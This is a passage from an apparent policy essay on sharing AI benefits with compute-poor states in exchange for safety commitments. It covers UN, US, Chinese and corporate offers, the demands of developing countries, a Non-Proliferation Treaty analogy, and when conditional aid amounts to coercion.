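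Recipients will also ask whether the access will last. In June 2026, Washington closed two Anthropic models to foreign nationals. A state that had organised its tax office or hospitals around those models would have lost them through no fault of its own. If a host sees a 20% chance of a similar cut-off in any year, the funder would have to offer almost 15 to beat the 11.8 available from rule-breakers.

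In states that host data centres, training local evaluators is probably the best use of the funder's money. The evaluators could help inspect the data centres, and the host state might trust them more than foreign inspectors. The funder would also have to pay for jobs for them there. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, so training alone might mainly supply staff to American companies.

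*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefits that alter the balance of power, which it calls power-sharing, from those that leave it roughly unchanged. According to the paper, a state asked to give up an advanced AI programme would probably want power-sharing. A real vote on when to release a model would qualify, but an invitation to contribute tests would not. Such an invitation would still be useful and easy to make, because most leading models work best in English and a local evaluator may find failures that the developer's staff would miss.

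### What has been offered so far

The largest proposal comes from UN secretary-general António Guterres, who called in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power (Anews, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). The $3 billion was a target, not pledged money. Guterres said it was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of the very largest companies, but it would be about 6% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the November 2026 rate. Split evenly among the 118 countries outside the seven AI initiatives, the fund would provide about $25 million each, or a third of GPT-4's estimated computing cost.

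The UN has made more progress in giving these countries a voice. It has appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, as The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026) reports, and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Guterres told the meeting that any future agreement must put safety first, and called for wider access to AI (allAfrica, 2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose requirements on developers.

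American offers have been smaller or more commercial. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, from chips to applications, subject to export controls. These packages may give Washington leverage by tying buyers to American suppliers, but they don't pay buyers to make safety commitments.

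China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 made shared benefits one of its three main principles. Dennis and colleagues report that it included support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products and services. China's new organisation in Shanghai also offers its members a forum that the United States does not lead. States with little computing power can therefore compare offers, and a funder that attaches strict safety conditions may lose them to one that asks only for diplomatic support.

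Companies have made some of the larger promises. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a $1 billion digital investment in Kenya, including a laboratory in Nairobi to help local entrepreneurs develop AI services. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI programmes in Africa. These projects may do a lot of good, but their main aims are growth and development.

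Most proposals that link benefits to safety have not been put into practice. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes several that combine coordination on safety with shared research or benefits. In one, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a coalition of states would regulate AI at home, prevent the spread of dangerous systems and compensate members for the cost of regulation. The compensation would be similar to what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund provided to countries that gave up CFCs.

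### What compute-poor states ask for

Officials from these countries tend to ask for the means to build AI as well as permission to use it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, which most lacked computing power, talent, data and money. Two months later, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, 20 times the UN target.

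Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, similarly argue that these countries want control over AI and the ability to develop their own. They warn that shared benefits may leave recipients dependent on the United States or China. They point to medicine, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but have usually not received the resulting products in return. Members of the World Health Organization are still negotiating over much the same problem.

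Wiaterek and Snoeij are researchers and do not represent these governments. India's position shows what greater bargaining power might achieve. When they wrote, India was OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google, so it could ask for frontier models and the means to develop its own in return for market access. A small country with few customers and no data centres would have to negotiate as part of a group to ask for the same.

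Existing restrictions also cause resentment. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls make countries less willing and less able to cooperate on safety. China has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a Chinese team wrote the report, although some contributors came from Brazil and Sri Lanka.

These demands create a conflict, because the benefits that recipients want most could help them compete. A compromise would be to build computing centres in these countries and allow local researchers to train models below an agreed size, with inspectors checking the larger runs. That would give a country such as Kenya much more independence than a subscription to an American chatbot, while keeping it well short of the frontier. An ambitious state like India might not accept the limit for long.

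The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced a similar conflict. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots, and from 1967 they won provisions on access to civilian technology and on eventual disarmament. They had leverage because several were close to being able to build a bomb.

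### Whether conditional help is coercion

Critics object that a rich funder can use conditions to force poor states into bad agreements. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could provide access on good terms, wait until the recipient depended on it, and then threaten to cut it off.

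Unconditional help does not secure a safety commitment. A host that receives 12 either way can earn another 11.8 by sheltering rule-breakers, so it ends with 23.8 if it opens its data centres to them and 12 if it refuses. If the funder pays only when the host refuses rule-breakers, the host gets 12 for refusing and 11.8 for opening. Unconditional help may create goodwill, and may be right for a country that needs hospitals or electricity, but it does not change which option earns the host more.

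Whether a condition is coercive depends largely on what happens to a state that refuses it. If the state keeps everything it already had, the funder has given it an extra option, but if it loses something it could previously buy or use, the offer is closer to a threat. A very poor state may still feel unable to refuse a generous offer, so the funder should also limit its conditions to safety. For example, it could reasonably require inspections of a data centre it had paid for, but not a vote on an unrelated UN resolution.

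Some safeguards would protect recipients from later threats. An independent panel could decide whether a breach had occurred, and the funder could give a year's notice before ending access for public services. The funder could also place money with a trustee in advance, so that a change of government in Washington would not end the payments. Each safeguard would make punishment slower or less certain, but would give recipients more reason to accept the agreement.

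This distinction is hard to apply cleanly to American export controls. If the United States let foreign data centres serve Chinese companies in exchange for safety inspections, the host country would be accepting inspections to recover business it had before the November 2026 rule. If the United States instead offered additional chips for inspected data centres, it would be seeking the same commitment without first taking anything away.
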